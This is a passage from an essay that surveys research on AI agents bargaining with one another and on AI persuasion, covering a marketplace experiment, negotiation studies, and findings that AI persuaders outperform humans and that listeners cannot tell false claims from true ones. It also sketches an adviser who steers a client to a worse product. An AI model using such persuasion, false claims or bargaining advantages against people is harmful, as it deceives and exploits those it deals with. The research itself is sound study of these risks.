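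VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports a total value of just over \$4,000, or about \$22 a deal. On average, sellers with Opus received \$2.68 more per item and buyers with Opus paid \$2.45 less, each more than a tenth of the typical price. For the same items sold in different markets, Opus sellers received \$3.64 more, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. The newsletter aianalyse reports an average price of \$24.18 when an Opus seller sold to a Haiku buyer and \$18.63 when both sides had Opus, though differences in the items sold may explain part of the gap.

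The price gap is a transfer from the person with the weaker agent to the person with the stronger one. But Opus agents also closed about two more deals each than Haiku agents, and a deal that both owners want creates surplus. People with Haiku agents therefore lost some money on the deals they made and missed other deals. All the participants worked for the company that ran the test. The agents were not learning from one round to the next, so the test is evidence about unequal bargaining, not shaping.

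Weak agents can accept deals that lose money, not just deals at a poor price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts in which each round of delay cost both sides 10% of the value. Models in the weakest group accepted contracts that lost them money in 22.4% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Without the cost of delay, the figures were 16.5%, 0% and 0%. The owner of an agent that signs such a contract would have been better off with no deal, even if the other side gains more than the owner loses.

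In *The Automated but Risky Game*, larger models likewise got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's did. Shoppers who use their own agent may therefore recover only part of what a seller's strong agent takes.

### Persuasion

A persuader changes what people believe about their payoffs without changing the payoffs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly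 improve the debaters' results.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A conversation with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 when it was restricted.

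*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on tailoring messages to the listener. One study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while a larger set of experiments found only small effects. A persuader may therefore need to know much less about an individual than LOLA needs to know about its opponent.

Hackenburg and colleagues also let each person give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over a neutral conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The extra money is a transfer from the listener to the charity, but a donor who values the cause may count it as a gain. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's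 effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero.

A single conversation therefore changes a decision more than a lasting preference. That could be enough to persuade a learner to cooperate in a stag hunt, and it is enough to sell product B.

### What fixes the game in practice

Outside options set the range within which two sides can bargain. Suppose a buyer can pay at most \$235,000 for a house and the seller already has an offer of \$215,000. An even split of the surplus gives a price of \$225,000. If the seller's other offer rises to \$230,000, the even split becomes \$232,500, and the buyer's gain falls from \$10,000 to \$2,500. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had language models negotiate a house sale with outside options like these. One buyer, for example, had young children and no other leads.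 Some models settled near \$225,000 whichever side had the stronger position, at least when the prompt did not describe the house. GPT-4o-mini did poorly as a seller even with the advantage, while GPT-4.1-nano often captured the whole surplus. These are older, small models, but they show that an agent can fail to use bargaining power that its owner has.

Payments can compensate whoever would otherwise lose, as in the hot-dog example, but only if the recipient can keep the money. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law now treats an AI as its owner's property, so the owner may take whatever the AI earns. A person can pay the firm behind an AI, but a court would not enforce an offer made to the AI itself.

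Repetition protects the weaker side only if that side can notice a loss and leave. Suppose the adviser's client keeps coming back to buy. If he notices after ten purchases that she has been recommending B, and leaves, she has earned 30. An honest adviser would need more than 30 purchases to earn more. If he never notices, she earns three times as much as an honest adviser would for as long as he stays. If he notices but has nowhere else to go, she may have no reason to change.

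The evidence on whether people notice a bad deal or a false claim is discouraging. In *Project Deal*, people whose agents ran on Opus and people whose agents ran on Haiku gave their deals the same average fairness rating, 4.05, according to the blogger dgallitelli. About 41% of participants had told their agents to bargain aggressively, which made little difference to the results. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.
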